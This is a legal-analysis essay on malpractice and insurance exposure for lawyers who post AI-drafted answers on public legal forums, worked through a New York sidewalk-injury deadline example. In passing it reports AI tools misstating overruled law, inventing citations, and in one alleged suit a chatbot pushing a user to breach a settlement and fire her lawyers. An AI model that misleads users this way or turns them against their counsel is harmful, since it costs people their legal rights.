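Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose judging a legal answer by what they call legal warrant. A statement has warrant if a legal authority actually entitles someone to make it in the situation at hand. For that, the authority has to meet five conditions:

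- It exists.
- It supports the statement.
- It applies to the case, including the place, the parties and the stage of the dispute.
- It is current on the relevant date.
- It has the status that the answer gives it, so that a dissent or a blog post does not appear as binding law.

Their main example closely resembles the sidewalk case. A person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An answer of "yes" could cite Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which is real, current and about appeal deadlines. But the next paragraph of the rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. This error would leave the person less time to prepare an appeal, while the error in the sidewalk answer could cause someone to lose their claim.

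A lawyer needs to check only some statements this way. Taranukhin and Shwartz would check those that might change what a reasonable layperson does. In a forum answer, these include all deadlines, conditions for bringing a claim and statements about where to file. They usually don't include background, such as an explanation of what negligence means.

The lawyer can test most of the conditions by opening the source and looking it up in a citator. It is harder to confirm that the source applies, because the rule that displaces it may be in a law the draft never mentions. To find that rule, the lawyer has to search from the facts rather than the draft: who the defendant is, where and when the event happened, and whether any of those facts brings in a special rule. Publishers' notes to statutes and practice guides on the type of defendant can help. Dahn concedes that when an AI answer is entirely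 wrong, reviewing the sources it cites does not always reveal the error.

Such a check takes time. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first reviewer building a test set on a narrow subject needs 10 to 20 minutes per question to pick out the claims in the answers and link them to sources, and that legal review adds 20 to 40 minutes for a difficult item. A forum answer that states one deadline should be quicker to check, but checking an answer in an unfamiliar field could easily take a lawyer longer than writing one in a familiar field without AI.

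### Checking the sidewalk answer

A draft that cites section 214 for the three-year deadline would pass four of the six tests in a full check.

| Question | What the lawyer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Section 214 is on the New York State Senate's website | Pass |
| Does it say this? | It sets a three-year limit for ordinary personal injury suits | Pass |
| Is it still good law? | It was in force on the day of the fall | Pass |
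| Does it have the status claimed? | It is a state statute, not commentary | Pass |
| Does it govern this place, date and type of defendant? | The place and date fit, but a different law sets the deadlines for claims against a city | Fail |
| Does it support the claim? | It does not show that this person has three years | Fail |

Both failures come from who the defendant is, so confirming that section 214 exists or running it through a citator would not expose the error.

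The post may not contain enough facts to identify the defendant. Taranukhin and Shwartz treat missing facts as a reason to narrow the answer, ask a question or add a warning. They also count a blanket refusal as a failure if part of the answer is well supported. Here the lawyer could write, "Injury suits against private owners in New York usually have a three-year limit. If the city is responsible, a notice of claim is generally due within 90 days, and the deadline for suing is one year and 90 days from the event."

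That answer is correct whichever defendant is responsible. But it contains two new deadlines, and the lawyer has to check both against sections 50-e and 50-i of the General Municipal Law before posting.

### What each kind of source can confirm

| Question | Free official sites and case databases | Paid database with a citator | AI research tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes, if the site covers it | Yes | Yes, if a link opens the full document |
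| Does it say this? | Yes, once the lawyer reads it | Yes, once the lawyer reads it | Only once the lawyer opens the source and reads it |
| Is it still good law? | Often for statutes; harder for cases | Usually, with the help of warning flags | Not from the answer alone |
| Does it govern this claim? | Sometimes, through government guides | Notes and practice guides help the lawyer decide | It may suggest exceptions, which the lawyer must then check |

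Free sources are enough to check many forum answers. The Senate's website has the text of all three New York statutes, and a lawyer who looked at the City Comptroller's booklet for claimants would catch the error in minutes. Free sources are less useful for checking cases, because a copy of an opinion doesn't usually show whether a later court overruled it.

Citators help lawyers check whether a case is still good law. The main ones are KeyCite on Westlaw and Shepard's on Lexis. A red flag in KeyCite means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point, so the lawyer still has to find out which point. A case without a flag can still describe law that has since been overruled. In a trial run before their main test, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws. It presented the standard as current, although the Supreme Court had abandoned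 it in 2022. The case it cited was still good law and had a positive Shepard's symbol, but that case described an older decision that the Supreme Court had since overruled.

LexisNexis now advertises that Lexis+ AI draws on case law reviewed through Shepard's. That should reduce reliance on overruled cases, but a citator symbol applies to a document, not to an AI tool's description of it.

In 2024, Westlaw's AI tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system added citations after writing the text and left out any case with a red flag. That would leave the statements that most needed checking without citations. A lawyer should therefore treat any statement of law without a citation as unverified, even when the sentences around it have links.

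Using a second AI system to check the first can help somewhat. Demir paired Gemini 3.8 Flash with a decision model, which returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. When Demir accepted Gemini's choice of holding only if the decision model agreed, wrong citations fell by half. This would help sort a long list of citations, but half of the errors remained. Taranukhin and Shwartz would let a model propose whether a source supports a claim, but they want a legal expert to confirm the result for high-risk claims, including those about deadlines.

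## Malpractice exposure for a wrong forum answer

To win a malpractice suit over a wrong deadline posted on a forum, a claimant generally has to prove that the lawyer owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful lawyer, and caused them harm with a measurable value. The mistake would often be the easiest part to prove, because the answer is in writing and anyone can compare it with the statute. Duty and causation would be much harder to prove.

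Breaking a conduct rule can be evidence of carelessness, but it does not prove the other elements of a malpractice claim. Under paragraph 20 of the Scope section of the Model Rules, a violation should not create a presumption that the lawyer breached a legal duty. A claimant could use the competence rule and bar guidance on checking AI output to help show what a careful lawyer would have done, but would still have to show that the lawyer owed them that care.

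### How a court finds a duty without a signed agreement

In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld malpractice liability for advice a lawyer gave in a single meeting. John Togstad went into hospital in August 1971 with a bulging artery, and during treatment he lost the ability to speak and most of the use of his right arm and leg. About 14 months later, his wife, Joan, met with the lawyer, Jerre Miller, for 45 minutes to an hour. She brought no medical records, they did not discuss a fee, and Miller never billed her. By her account, he took notes, asked questions and told her that he did not think they had a case. She did not see another lawyer for a year, and by then Minnesota's two-year deadline for patients to sue had passed.

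Miller remembered telling her only that his firm would not be interested in the case, that it had no expertise in medical malpractice, and that she should promptly ask another lawyer if she wanted a second opinion. The jury evidently believed her and put the couple's losses at $649,500, including $610,500 for John Togstad. The court upheld the verdict. The evidence of negligence was that Miller had not mentioned the two-year deadline and had given an opinion without minimal research, such as reading the hospital records. A lawyer who posts an AI-drafted answer without reading it has done even less research than Miller did.

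The *Restatement (Third) of the Law Governing Lawyers* also makes reliance important. Under its test, a person who shows that they want a lawyer's services becomes a client if the lawyer agrees, or if the lawyer does not refuse and knows or should know that the person is reasonably relying on the lawyer. The *Restatement* recognizes a narrower duty to non-clients who rely on a lawyer's opinion at the lawyer's invitation, unless their connection to the lawyer is too remote.

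The lawyer's best argument is that relying on a forum answer is not reasonable. Joan Togstad had a private appointment, told Miller "everything that happened at the hospital" and left believing that she had received a "qualified, quality legal opinion". Someone who posts a paragraph under a username and scrolls past a notice that no answer is legal advice has much less reason to believe that. The lack of a fee is a weaker argument, since the Togstads paid nothing either.

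New York courts are stricter than Minnesota's. They generally look for an explicit undertaking by the lawyer to perform a specific task, and a claimant's own belief that they had a lawyer is not enough. The same wrong answer may therefore create a duty in Minnesota but not in New York.

The example closest to the sidewalk case comes from an article that Steven Lewis, a Sacramento lawyer, wrote for the State Bar of California in about 2001. At a party, a lawyer casually told another guest that she had one year to sue over an accident. The guest waited ten months to hire an injury lawyer, then learned that she was too late to claim against the public body responsible for the dangerous intersection where it happened. She sued the lawyer from the party. Lewis does not name the case or give its outcome, so his account shows only that people bring such claims.

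Lewis thought chat rooms and newsgroups carried the same risk. The American Bankruptcy Institute had published a similar warning around 2000, using the example of a lawyer who replies "I don't think you should file a lawsuit" to someone in a chat room who has a good case. Neither article identifies a suit over an online answer, and both rely on analogies to conversations in offices, on the telephone and at parties, where the lawyer at least knows that a particular person is listening.

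### The sidewalk answer as a claim

Suppose the lawyer in the sidewalk example posts this on March 26, 2026: "Because you fell on March 5, 2026, you have until March 5, 2029 to sue." The person believes it and misses both real deadlines, the first of them 69 days after the post. In January 2029 they see an injury lawyer, who tells them it is too late to pursue their claim against the city.

**Duty.** The answer applies the law to this person's own dates, and the lawyer did not refuse to help. In a state that follows *Togstad*, the person could reasonably argue that they became a client for this one question. In New York, they would have to persuade a court that posting a reply was an explicit undertaking, which is doubtful.

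The claim is strong on breach. In *Smith v. Lewis* (1975), California's Supreme Court expected lawyers to find even rules that are not commonly known if standard research would reveal them, according to the State Bar of California's article. A New York court would probably expect a lawyer to find the 90-day notice rule, which the City Comptroller explains in a free booklet. Juries usually decide breach after hearing other lawyers testify about what a careful lawyer would have done. The lawyer could point out that the question did not say who lived in the adjoining house, and that three years might have been right for a claim against the owner. But a careful lawyer would have said that the answer depended on who was responsible.

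**Causation.** The person must prove that they would have met the correct deadlines if they had known them, and that they would then have won against the city. Lawyers call the second requirement a "case within a case." In *Togstad*, the only defendants were a lawyer and his firm, but the jury still heard doctors disagree about whether a half-closed clamp or blood clots had caused the paralysis.

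A sidewalk claim can easily fail at this stage. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, a person sued the city and a landlord after tripping on a loose brick. Both defendants won without a trial, and a New York appeals court upheld the result in June 2026, according to Flanagan (*Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys’ Faulty Reliance*, 2026). A forum lawyer facing a malpractice suit could raise every defense the city would have raised. If the city had no prior notice of the defect and had not caused it, the missed deadline probably caused the malpractice plaintiff no loss.

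The damage also depends on the adjoining building. If the person had fallen outside a shop, its owner would probably have been liable, and the three-year limit would have been right for a suit against that owner. The person could still have recovered from the owner in January 2029, so the same careless answer might have done little or no damage.

Suppose the lost claim against the city was worth $100,000, but the person had been drinking and was 30% to blame for the fall. New York generally reduces damages by the injured person's share of fault, which leaves $70,000. If the jury also found the person 25% to blame for trusting a forum post, the lawyer would owe $52,500. These figures assume the person would probably have won. If their chance of beating the city was only 40%, they would usually recover nothing from the lawyer, rather than 40% of the claim's value.

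The second reduction reflects the person's own failure to consult a lawyer. Justia tells users to consult a lawyer before acting on an answer, and a defendant would rely heavily on that warning. Lewis cites a 1995 decision, *Whirlpool v. GN Holdings*, in which a federal appeals court presumed that a plaintiff had information readily available to the public. By that reasoning, a court could expect an injured person to find the Comptroller's booklet.

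That argument is weaker against an individual. *Whirlpool* was a company's fraud claim, and courts expect companies to investigate. A layperson asks a lawyer about a deadline because they don't know where to look, and a confident answer removes the main reason to keep looking. But a jury could reasonably ask why someone with a serious injury waited almost three years to speak to a lawyer.

The malpractice claim has its own deadline. New York's three-year limit generally runs from the malpractice, not from its discovery, so the safest assumption is that the person must sue the lawyer by March 26, 2029. Someone who trusted the post until the deadline it gave, March 5, would have three weeks left to find a malpractice lawyer and file.

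### How the result changes with the facts

| What happened | Did the lawyer owe a duty? | Main difficulty for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer posted only the general three-year rule | Probably not | The lawyer did not advise this person |
| The lawyer applied the rule to the person's dates | Possibly where courts focus on reliance; doubtful in New York | Showing that it was reasonable to rely on a forum post |
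| The lawyer did the same but added a disclaimer | Less likely | The warning not to rely on the answer |
| The lawyer repeated the deadline in a private email about hiring them | Probably | Proving that the claim against the city would have succeeded |
| A stranger with a similar injury read the post a year later | Almost certainly not | The lawyer did not know that this person existed |

A disclaimer helps by making reliance less reasonable. It can't work as a waiver, because Model Rule 1.8(h) forbids lawyers from limiting their malpractice liability to a client in advance unless another lawyer represents the client in making that agreement. A lawyer who writes "This is general information and may not fit your case" gives the reader a reason to check the answer. That is therefore more useful than "I accept no liability for errors," which implies that the lawyer would otherwise be liable.

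The private email changes the lawyer's position most. The person has now asked a particular lawyer for help while considering hiring them, and the lawyer has replied to that person alone. Under the *Restatement*, a lawyer must use reasonable care when giving legal services to a prospective client. California extends the lawyer's fiduciary duties to preliminary consultations even if the person never hires the lawyer, as Lewis notes. The lawyer could also have asked by email who owned the house, so they can no longer say that the forum prevented them from asking.

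The lawyer can also reduce the risk by emailing a correction. If the lawyer corrects the error before June 3, 2026, the person can still serve the notice on time. From then until June 3, 2027, a court may allow a late notice. A prompt correction would often prevent the loss, or at least shift attention to why the person did not act on it.

People who come across the post later far outnumber askers but have the weakest claim. New York generally lets a non-client sue a lawyer for negligence only if their relationship was close to that of lawyer and client. In *Prudential v. Dewey Ballantine* (1992), the state's highest court found such a relationship where a law firm had addressed an opinion letter to a particular lender, knowing the lender would rely on it. The lender still lost, because the firm's general assurances did not breach its duty.

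Courts have been wary of extending liability further since *Ultramares* (1931), a case about accountants in which Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A forum answer that stays online for years and reaches hundreds of readers fits that description well. The limit protects lawyers who write for the public, but it leaves most people who might be misled by a wrong answer with no claim against its author. If the lawyer replies to a reader's comment about their own fall, the lawyer is again answering a particular person.

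### What AI drafting changes

Using AI to draft an answer should not affect whether the lawyer owed a duty, just as it should not affect whether the asker became a client. The exception for duty is an answer openly labeled as an unchecked chatbot draft, because a reader would struggle to show that relying on it was reasonable.

The use of AI matters when a claimant tries to prove breach. The plaintiff's lawyer in *Landberg* cited three cases that did not exist and told the court that he had found them on Westlaw or Lexis, in a book or in another brief. He later admitted that AI had invented them. The court fined him $8,000 and his firm $2,500. As quoted by Flanagan, the court wrote that stories about the technology's unreliability in legal work "have been widespread in the media for years." Although the court was sanctioning conduct over a brief, not ruling on malpractice, a claimant could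 cite the decision against a lawyer who claims not to have known how chatbots fail.

Commentators mostly treat the use of unchecked AI output as ordinary negligence. National Law Review's *New ABA Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* compares AI output to the work of junior lawyers and law students, which a good lawyer vets before using. LGWM's *AI HALLUCINATIONS AND LEGAL MALPRACTICE* likens failing to verify AI citations to careless legal research or failing to find the controlling authority. On this view, courts don't need a new standard for AI, because the existing one already covers lawyers who fail to research the law.

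Christopher Hart, a Boston lawyer quoted in New England Biz Law Update's *Experts foresee possible legal malpractice risk for those who eschew AI* (2026), sees "clear guardrails" against misusing AI but no standard of care for using it appropriately. Posting a chatbot's draft unread violates those guardrails. Hart also expects that clients will one day sue lawyers for failing to use AI, but he knew of no such claim. For now, a lawyer who writes forum answers by hand has little reason to fear such a suit.

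A lawyer who posts an AI draft without reading it also loses a useful defense. Where the law is unsettled, courts usually forgive a lawyer who researched the question and made a reasonable judgment that turned out to be wrong, but a lawyer who never read the draft made no judgment. The failure to read it may be easy to prove, because the saved chatbot conversation could show that the draft appeared less than a minute before the lawyer posted it.

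In the sidewalk example, proof of AI use would add little. The 90-day rule is settled and easy to find, so a lawyer who gave the wrong deadline from memory would also have trouble defending the answer. It would matter more in a dispute over an unclear rule, or if the lawyer claimed to have checked the answer.

AI may increase a lawyer's exposure mainly by leading them to post more answers, including on subjects they don't know well. Each tailored answer is another chance that someone will rely on an error. If the lawyer missed the error because the field was unfamiliar, a jury would be unlikely to accept that as an excuse.

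### Lawsuits over AI errors so far

Malpractice suits over AI errors are much harder to find than sanctions. About a dozen searches found no case in which a client sued a lawyer over an AI error, but they were far from a full search of court records. Some disputes also settle before anyone sues, or go to private arbitration. Claims of some kind are clearly reaching insurers. Eileen Garczynski, who runs an annual survey of malpractice claims, told New England Biz Law Update in May 2026 that AI-related claims had shown a "huge uptick".

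In one prominent malpractice suit involving AI, the plaintiff was the one that misused it. Bloomberg Law's *Memphis Law Firm Sanctioned Over Repeated Misuse of GenAI Tools* (2026) reports that Reaves Law Firm sued Baker Donelson, a much larger firm that had represented it in an employment case that ended in a judgment of more than $3.6 million against Reaves. Reaves then filed papers containing invented quotations in the malpractice suit, and in June 2026 a federal judge ordered it to pay Baker Donelson for the misuse. The judge did not decide in that order whether Baker Donelson had been negligent.

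Other clients may have grounds to sue. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York federal judge struck a lawyer's filings and entered a default judgment against the client, NYSBA reports. That client can trace the loss directly to the lawyer's conduct, which is unusual, but would still have to show that they could have won, or at least lost by less, with a lawyer who cited real cases.

Most clients of sanctioned lawyers would find that harder. The person who fell in *Landberg* had lost in the trial court before the lawyer filed the brief with the invented cases. To recover, they would have to prove that a brief citing real cases would have won the appeal and that the claim would then have succeeded. The asylum seekers in *Lnu* won their appeal despite their lawyers' fake citations. The difficulty of proving that fake citations caused a loss may be one reason so few of the hundreds of sanctions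 against American lawyers seem to have led to malpractice suits.

A forum user would also have difficulty finding a lawyer to take the case. A malpractice lawyer working on contingency would have to prove a duty that the forum's terms disclaim, hire an expert, and in effect try the sidewalk claim against the city as well. The likely damages for a broken wrist may not justify that work. A lawyer is more likely to take a claim like the Togstads', which involved lifelong paralysis, even if the duty is doubtful.

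### Who pays when the vendor's tool was wrong

If a lawyer has to pay for an AI error, the AI vendor usually won't share the cost. Insurance Insider US reported in May 2026 that plaintiffs were not naming legal AI vendors in negligence cases where a law firm had relied on AI output. Its source, Testudo, which arranges insurance for AI risks, said that vendors transfer liability to whoever deploys their technology, and that the law firm absorbs it by reviewing the output before anyone outside the firm sees it.

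A lawyer can owe far more for a wrong answer than they can recover from the chatbot's vendor. Suppose the forum lawyer pays $20 a month for a chatbot, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If the lawyer owed $52,500 for the sidewalk answer, they could recover at most $240 from the vendor, and only by proving that the vendor breached the contract. A large firm may be able to negotiate better terms, but a solo practitioner who accepts a consumer agreement online generally cannot.

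Shifting responsibility from the vendor to the lawyer is harsh when the lawyer checked the output and missed a subtle error the tool introduced. It is easier to defend when the lawyer did not check, because the vendor can say it sold a drafting aid to a professional whose job was to review the draft. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 also forbids using its services to provide tailored legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. A lawyer who posted a draft unread would have trouble showing that their involvement was appropriate.

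The contract between the lawyer and the vendor does not bind the person who read the answer. That person could try to sue the vendor, but would have to show that a company they had never dealt with owed them a duty. A suit filed in March 2026 may show how courts treat claims against AI companies by people who were not using the product. According to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, the insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT pushed a woman to breach her settlement of a disability claim and file dozens of pointless motions. Court documents cited in Best Law Firms' *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure* say the chatbot also encouraged her to fire her lawyers, who had disagreed with her about reopening the case. Nippon wants to hold OpenAI liable for advice that no lawyer reviewed. When a lawyer posts an AI draft on a forum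 under their own name, the injured person can find a defendant much more easily.

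## What insurers report and what policies cover

A lawyer sued over a forum answer will usually turn to a lawyers' professional liability (LPL) policy to pay for a defense and any damages. Insurers report that they have started to receive malpractice claims involving AI, but most of their published evidence concerns large firms. Policy wording is also often a poor fit for free answers to strangers.

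### What the EPIC survey measured

The best-known figures come from Eileen Garczynski's annual survey for EPIC, an insurance broker. For the 2026 survey, she questioned senior claims executives at 13 lawyers' professional liability insurers, which together insure more than 80% of the 200 largest American law firms. Seven reported an increase in AI-related claims over the past year. In *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026), Garczynski says that in earlier years insurers had worried about AI but weren't seeing claims.

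EPIC's announcement does not define "AI-related". According to *More claims, bigger losses, new tech risks* (Sullivan, 2026), the survey asked about "actual AI-related malpractice claims", which excludes general worry but does not specify how a claim must involve AI. A claim over an invented case in a brief could qualify, and so could one over a client's confidential file pasted into a chatbot. The result also counts insurers instead of claims, so an insurer whose AI claims rose from zero to one would give the same answer as one whose claims rose from 10 to 50.

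Most of the survey concerns work very different from answering questions on a public legal forum. Nine of the 13 insurers had set aside money for at least one claim above $100 million in the previous two years. Of the 15 claims of that size, only one appears to have involved litigation. Some of the 13 may also insure small firms, but the published results do not separate claims by firm size.

This could skew the picture for solo lawyers in either direction. They have fewer colleagues to catch a chatbot's mistakes, so more errors should get through. But their clients usually have less money at stake, and a small loss may not justify a malpractice suit.

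### Reports from insurers of smaller firms

Insurers whose clients are more like the typical forum lawyer offer little evidence of a surge in claims involving AI. LAWPRO (2026), which insures lawyers in Ontario, reported that its 2025 claims were spread across areas of law much as in the past. Real estate and litigation made up about half, and the main causes were still "human" errors in managing a practice.

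In Oregon, lawyers in private practice whose main office is in the state, whether solo or in firms, must buy basic cover from the Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund. In 2026, $3,500 buys $300,000 of cover and another $75,000 for claims expenses, according to the fund's *Who Qualifies for PLF Coverage?* In *Beyond the Silver Bullet*, an article in the fund's newsletter, Dao (2026) writes that most claims tied to practice management come from failures of process, such as a missed deadline, rather than ignorance of the law. Dao treats legal errors as a separate risk that grows when lawyers are rushed. The sidewalk answer is a legal error because the lawyer never found the right deadline.

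These reports are weak evidence that AI errors are rare, because malpractice claims can arrive years after the mistake. The person in the sidewalk example would not discover the problem until January 2029.

### Whether a free answer is a covered service

An LPL policy covers claims that arise from professional services, called "legal services" in some policies, and each insurer writes its own definition of the term. The Bar Plan's *Lawyers’ Professional Liability Insurance Policy* (2025) covers services that the insured performs "for others" as a lawyer, and its definition mentions neither a fee nor a client. National Union Fire Insurance Company's *Lawyers Professional Liability Insurance Policy* (2022) has similar wording and adds a clause that covers writing "legal research papers or similar legal materials", provided the lawyer's fees do not exceed $10,000. A lawyer could argue that a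 general answer on a forum counts as similar legal material, although a two-paragraph post does not closely resemble a research paper.

Other definitions are narrower. OBLIC's *Professional Liability Claims Made and Reported Policy* (2016), an Ohio form, covers services in a "lawyer-client capacity" and volunteer work for Ohio bar associations and for nonprofits that provide free legal services. The insurer may have changed the form since. Wesco's definition requires a fee that benefits the insured firm, except for charitable work the firm has approved. An insurance agent's blog reproduces that definition in *Attorney malpractice insurance legal services defined (almost)*.

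| Policy | A free answer to a non-client on a commercial forum |
|---|---|
| The Bar Plan | Probably a covered service if the lawyer answered this person's question |
| National Union | Probably a covered service; the author clause might help with a general answer |
| OBLIC | Doubtful, though an answer through a nonprofit service could qualify |
| Wesco | Doubtful, because an answer posted to attract paying clients is hard to call charitable |

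Malpractice insurance can cover unpaid work. *Legal Services Provided Without Charge in Settlement of Prior Claims* (2013) describes *Admiral v. Marsh*, in which a federal court in Virginia held that unpaid work counted as professional services under a lawyers' professional liability policy. But the recipient was already a client and had given up earlier malpractice claims in exchange for the work, so the case offers only modest support for covering a lawyer who answered a stranger's question. In Ontario, standard cover generally extends to free work that meets the policy's definition of professional services, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *LAWPRO E&O Insurance*.

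The lawyer's best defense to the malpractice suit is that the asker never became a client, and in practice this conflicts with OBLIC's wording less than it seems to. A person who sues will probably allege that they were a client, and an insurer's duty to defend usually depends on the allegations. National Union promises to defend even groundless claims if they seek damages to which the policy applies. If the lawyer then proves there was no client relationship, there will usually be nothing to pay. The gap in coverage arises when a court finds that the lawyer owed a duty to someone who was not a client.

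Legal defense may be the most valuable part of the coverage for a lawyer who answers questions on a forum. Defeating the sidewalk claim could cost the lawyer more than the $52,500 at stake. Under The Bar Plan's policy form, defense costs reduce the amount left to pay damages.

### Why the policy in force in 2029 matters

LPL policies are generally "claims-made", which means that the policy in force when the claim arrives is the one that applies. If the lawyer posted the sidewalk answer on March 26, 2026 and received a demand for money in February 2029, the policy in force then would apply. But National Union's form excludes mistakes made before a "retroactive date", so a lawyer who lets coverage lapse and then buys a new policy may not be covered for old answers that are still online.

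Coverage also depends on what the lawyer knew before the claim. Suppose that in October 2027 another lawyer comments under the answer that claims against the city require notice within 90 days. The author now has good reason to expect a claim. Under The Bar Plan's policy, the author can report the mistake during the 2027 policy period, and a later claim will count as made in that period. If the author renews without reporting it, the 2029 policy will not pay, because the author knew of the problem before that policy began.

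National Union considers what the lawyer knew when its first policy in an unbroken series of renewals began. A lawyer it has insured continuously since before March 2026 would therefore not lose cover just because they learned of the mistake in 2027.

A lawyer who stops practicing has to buy extra time to report new claims, which matters if hundreds of the lawyer's old answers are still online. The Bar Plan charges 160% of the annual premium for three years of extra time, but gives unlimited time free to a retiring lawyer who is at least 55 and has been insured there for the previous three years.

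### Fines, sanctions and disciplinary costs

Neither The Bar Plan's policy form nor National Union's covers fines or court sanctions. In the same newsletter as Dao's article, Heather Bowman, the Oregon fund's general counsel, explains that paying sanctions would make them less of a deterrent. The fund makes a narrow exception when a judge sanctions only the client because of the lawyer's mere negligence.

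For forum answers, the cost of responding to a bar complaint is the greater concern. National Union reimburses up to $25,000 in defense costs for each disciplinary proceeding, but not penalties. The proceeding must concern the lawyer's conduct in performing professional legal services. A complaint that the lawyer gave a client the wrong deadline would fit that description much better than one that the lawyer falsely told Avvo that no AI had written the answer. The Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's *2026 PLF Primary Coverage Plan* (2026) excludes disciplinary proceedings.

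### What the AI exclusions say

The broadest AI exclusion to attract wide attention comes from the insurer W. R. Berkley, which calls the wording "absolute". Berkley designed it for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, the category that includes LPL. According to the National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, it removes cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence." Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that it also names creating or disseminating content using AI, and failing to identify AI content that came from someone else.

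Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* quotes Berkley's definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Read literally, that could include a spam filter or the ranking of search results. Another insurer, Hamilton, limits its definition to generative AI, but its wording for linking a claim to AI is equally broad: "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving".

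The phrase "arising out of" largely determines how broadly these exclusions apply. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, explains that courts usually require only some causal connection, so AI need not be the direct cause of the loss. Either exclusion would clearly apply to an unread chatbot draft with the wrong deadline. If the lawyer wrote the wrong deadline from memory and used a chatbot only to shorten the text, the insurer would have a much weaker argument, because the same loss would have happened without AI.

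Lawyers for policyholders reply that courts read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. Policyholder Pulse adds that an insurer generally has to defend an entire suit if it mixes excluded and covered allegations, and argues that courts may refuse to enforce an exclusion so broad that it eliminates the cover the customer bought.

The Bar Plan's policy form shows why a broad phrase cannot always have its broadest meaning. It excludes claims "based upon or arising out of" bodily injury. Read as broadly as possible, that exclusion would remove cover for any claim that a lawyer mishandled an injury case, including the sidewalk claim. Yet the same policy uses work for an injured client as an example of how its limits apply to a covered claim.

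The argument that an AI exclusion removes most of a policy's cover is less useful to a lawyer who answers questions on online forums. It might persuade a court if a firm uses AI in nearly all its work, but a solo practitioner who uses a chatbot only for forum answers would still have cover for almost everything else.

Berkley's words "actual or alleged" could also affect how an injured person pleads the case. Describing the chatbot in the complaint may help prove carelessness, but it may also give the insurer a reason not to pay. In the sidewalk example, AI use adds little to the proof, so the claimant's lawyer might prefer not to mention it. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* says of AI claims generally that cover often depends on the legal nature of the claim and how the plaintiff frames it.

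Because LPL policies are claims-made, a new exclusion can also affect old answers. If an insurer adds an AI exclusion at the 2028 renewal and keeps it in 2029, the lawyer could lose cover for a claim over an answer posted in 2026, when the policy did not mention AI. Policyholder Pulse suggests looking to older policies without AI exclusions, but its advice concerns general liability policies that cover events during the policy period, whenever the claim arrives. That approach would not normally help a lawyer with claims-made cover.

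### The general liability exclusions are different

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard insurance forms, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions in January 2026. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, which a law firm might use when a visitor slips in its lobby. If legal advice causes someone to lose the right to sue the city, the loss is financial, and the firm would ordinarily look to its lawyers' professional liability (LPL) policy.

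The broadest of the three ISO forms excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. The second, reproduced in ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The third excludes bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work.

The first two could matter if a chatbot draft falsely accused a named landlord of fraud. Even then, The Bar Plan's and National Union's LPL forms both cover defamation that happens in the course of legal services. A lawyer who reads that "insurers are excluding AI" should therefore check which policy the report is about.

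### How common AI exclusions are in lawyers' policies

Most accounts agree that the majority of lawyers' professional liability (LPL) policies have no AI exclusion. Sean Burke, a broker quoted in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, says the "vast majority" have none, and that underwriters expect to cover claims involving AI when firms use it appropriately. Mark Bassingthwaighte, risk manager at ALPS, which insures solo lawyers and small firms, says much the same in *Insurance Coverage Issues for Lawyers in the Era of Generative AI*.

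The specimen policies are consistent with that view. The Bar Plan's 2025 form doesn't name AI, and neither do the 22 exclusions listed in the contents of Oregon's 2026 plan. National Union's form has no AI exclusion either, but it dates from January 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Insurers can add exclusions to any of these forms by endorsement, an attachment that changes the standard policy.

Other reports describe insurers starting to restrict coverage for AI claims. Brokers told Insurance Insider US in May 2026 that they had seen some sweeping exclusions on lawyers' policies and expected more, although these were not yet widespread. Some insurers had instead set a lower limit for AI claims. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) reported in August that insurers were rapidly adding broad exclusions to E&O and other business policies at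 renewal, but it was not specifically about lawyers' policies.

These accounts are compatible because the first group describes most existing policies and the second describes what some insurers are adding. Neither includes a count. Competition may slow the spread of exclusions, because a firm that dislikes one can look for another insurer. Garczynski told Snape that the LPL market was relatively stable, with plenty of insurers' money available. A solo practitioner has less bargaining power than a large firm and may have no broker to negotiate the wording. The endorsements on that lawyer's next renewal are better evidence of coverage than any description of the market.

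### Whether an unread draft is a professional service

An insurer can contest a claim even if the policy has no AI exclusion. Bassingthwaighte warns that an insurer could argue that a lawyer who blindly relied on a chatbot provided no professional service, so the policy covers nothing. Burke expects insurers to argue something similar about an inadequately checked brief with six invented cases. Lynda Bennett, who represents policyholders, also cautioned in the ABA Journal's *Does your professional liability insurance cover AI mistakes?* that using AI might not count as a professional service, particularly if a court has sanctioned the lawyer.

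The argument has some appeal when the lawyer only pasted a question into a chatbot and pasted back the reply. Someone who asked the chatbot directly would not say that a lawyer had advised them.

But it would remove cover for serious carelessness, which is one of the main reasons to buy malpractice insurance. The Bar Plan's definition depends on whether the insured performed a service for others as a lawyer, and it sets no minimum amount of thought. In *Togstad*, the court treated an opinion given without minimal research as negligent legal advice. A lawyer who signs an assistant's letter without reading it also exercises no judgment, but a claim over that letter would look like ordinary malpractice. A forum reader sees an answer from a named lawyer, however little work the lawyer did.

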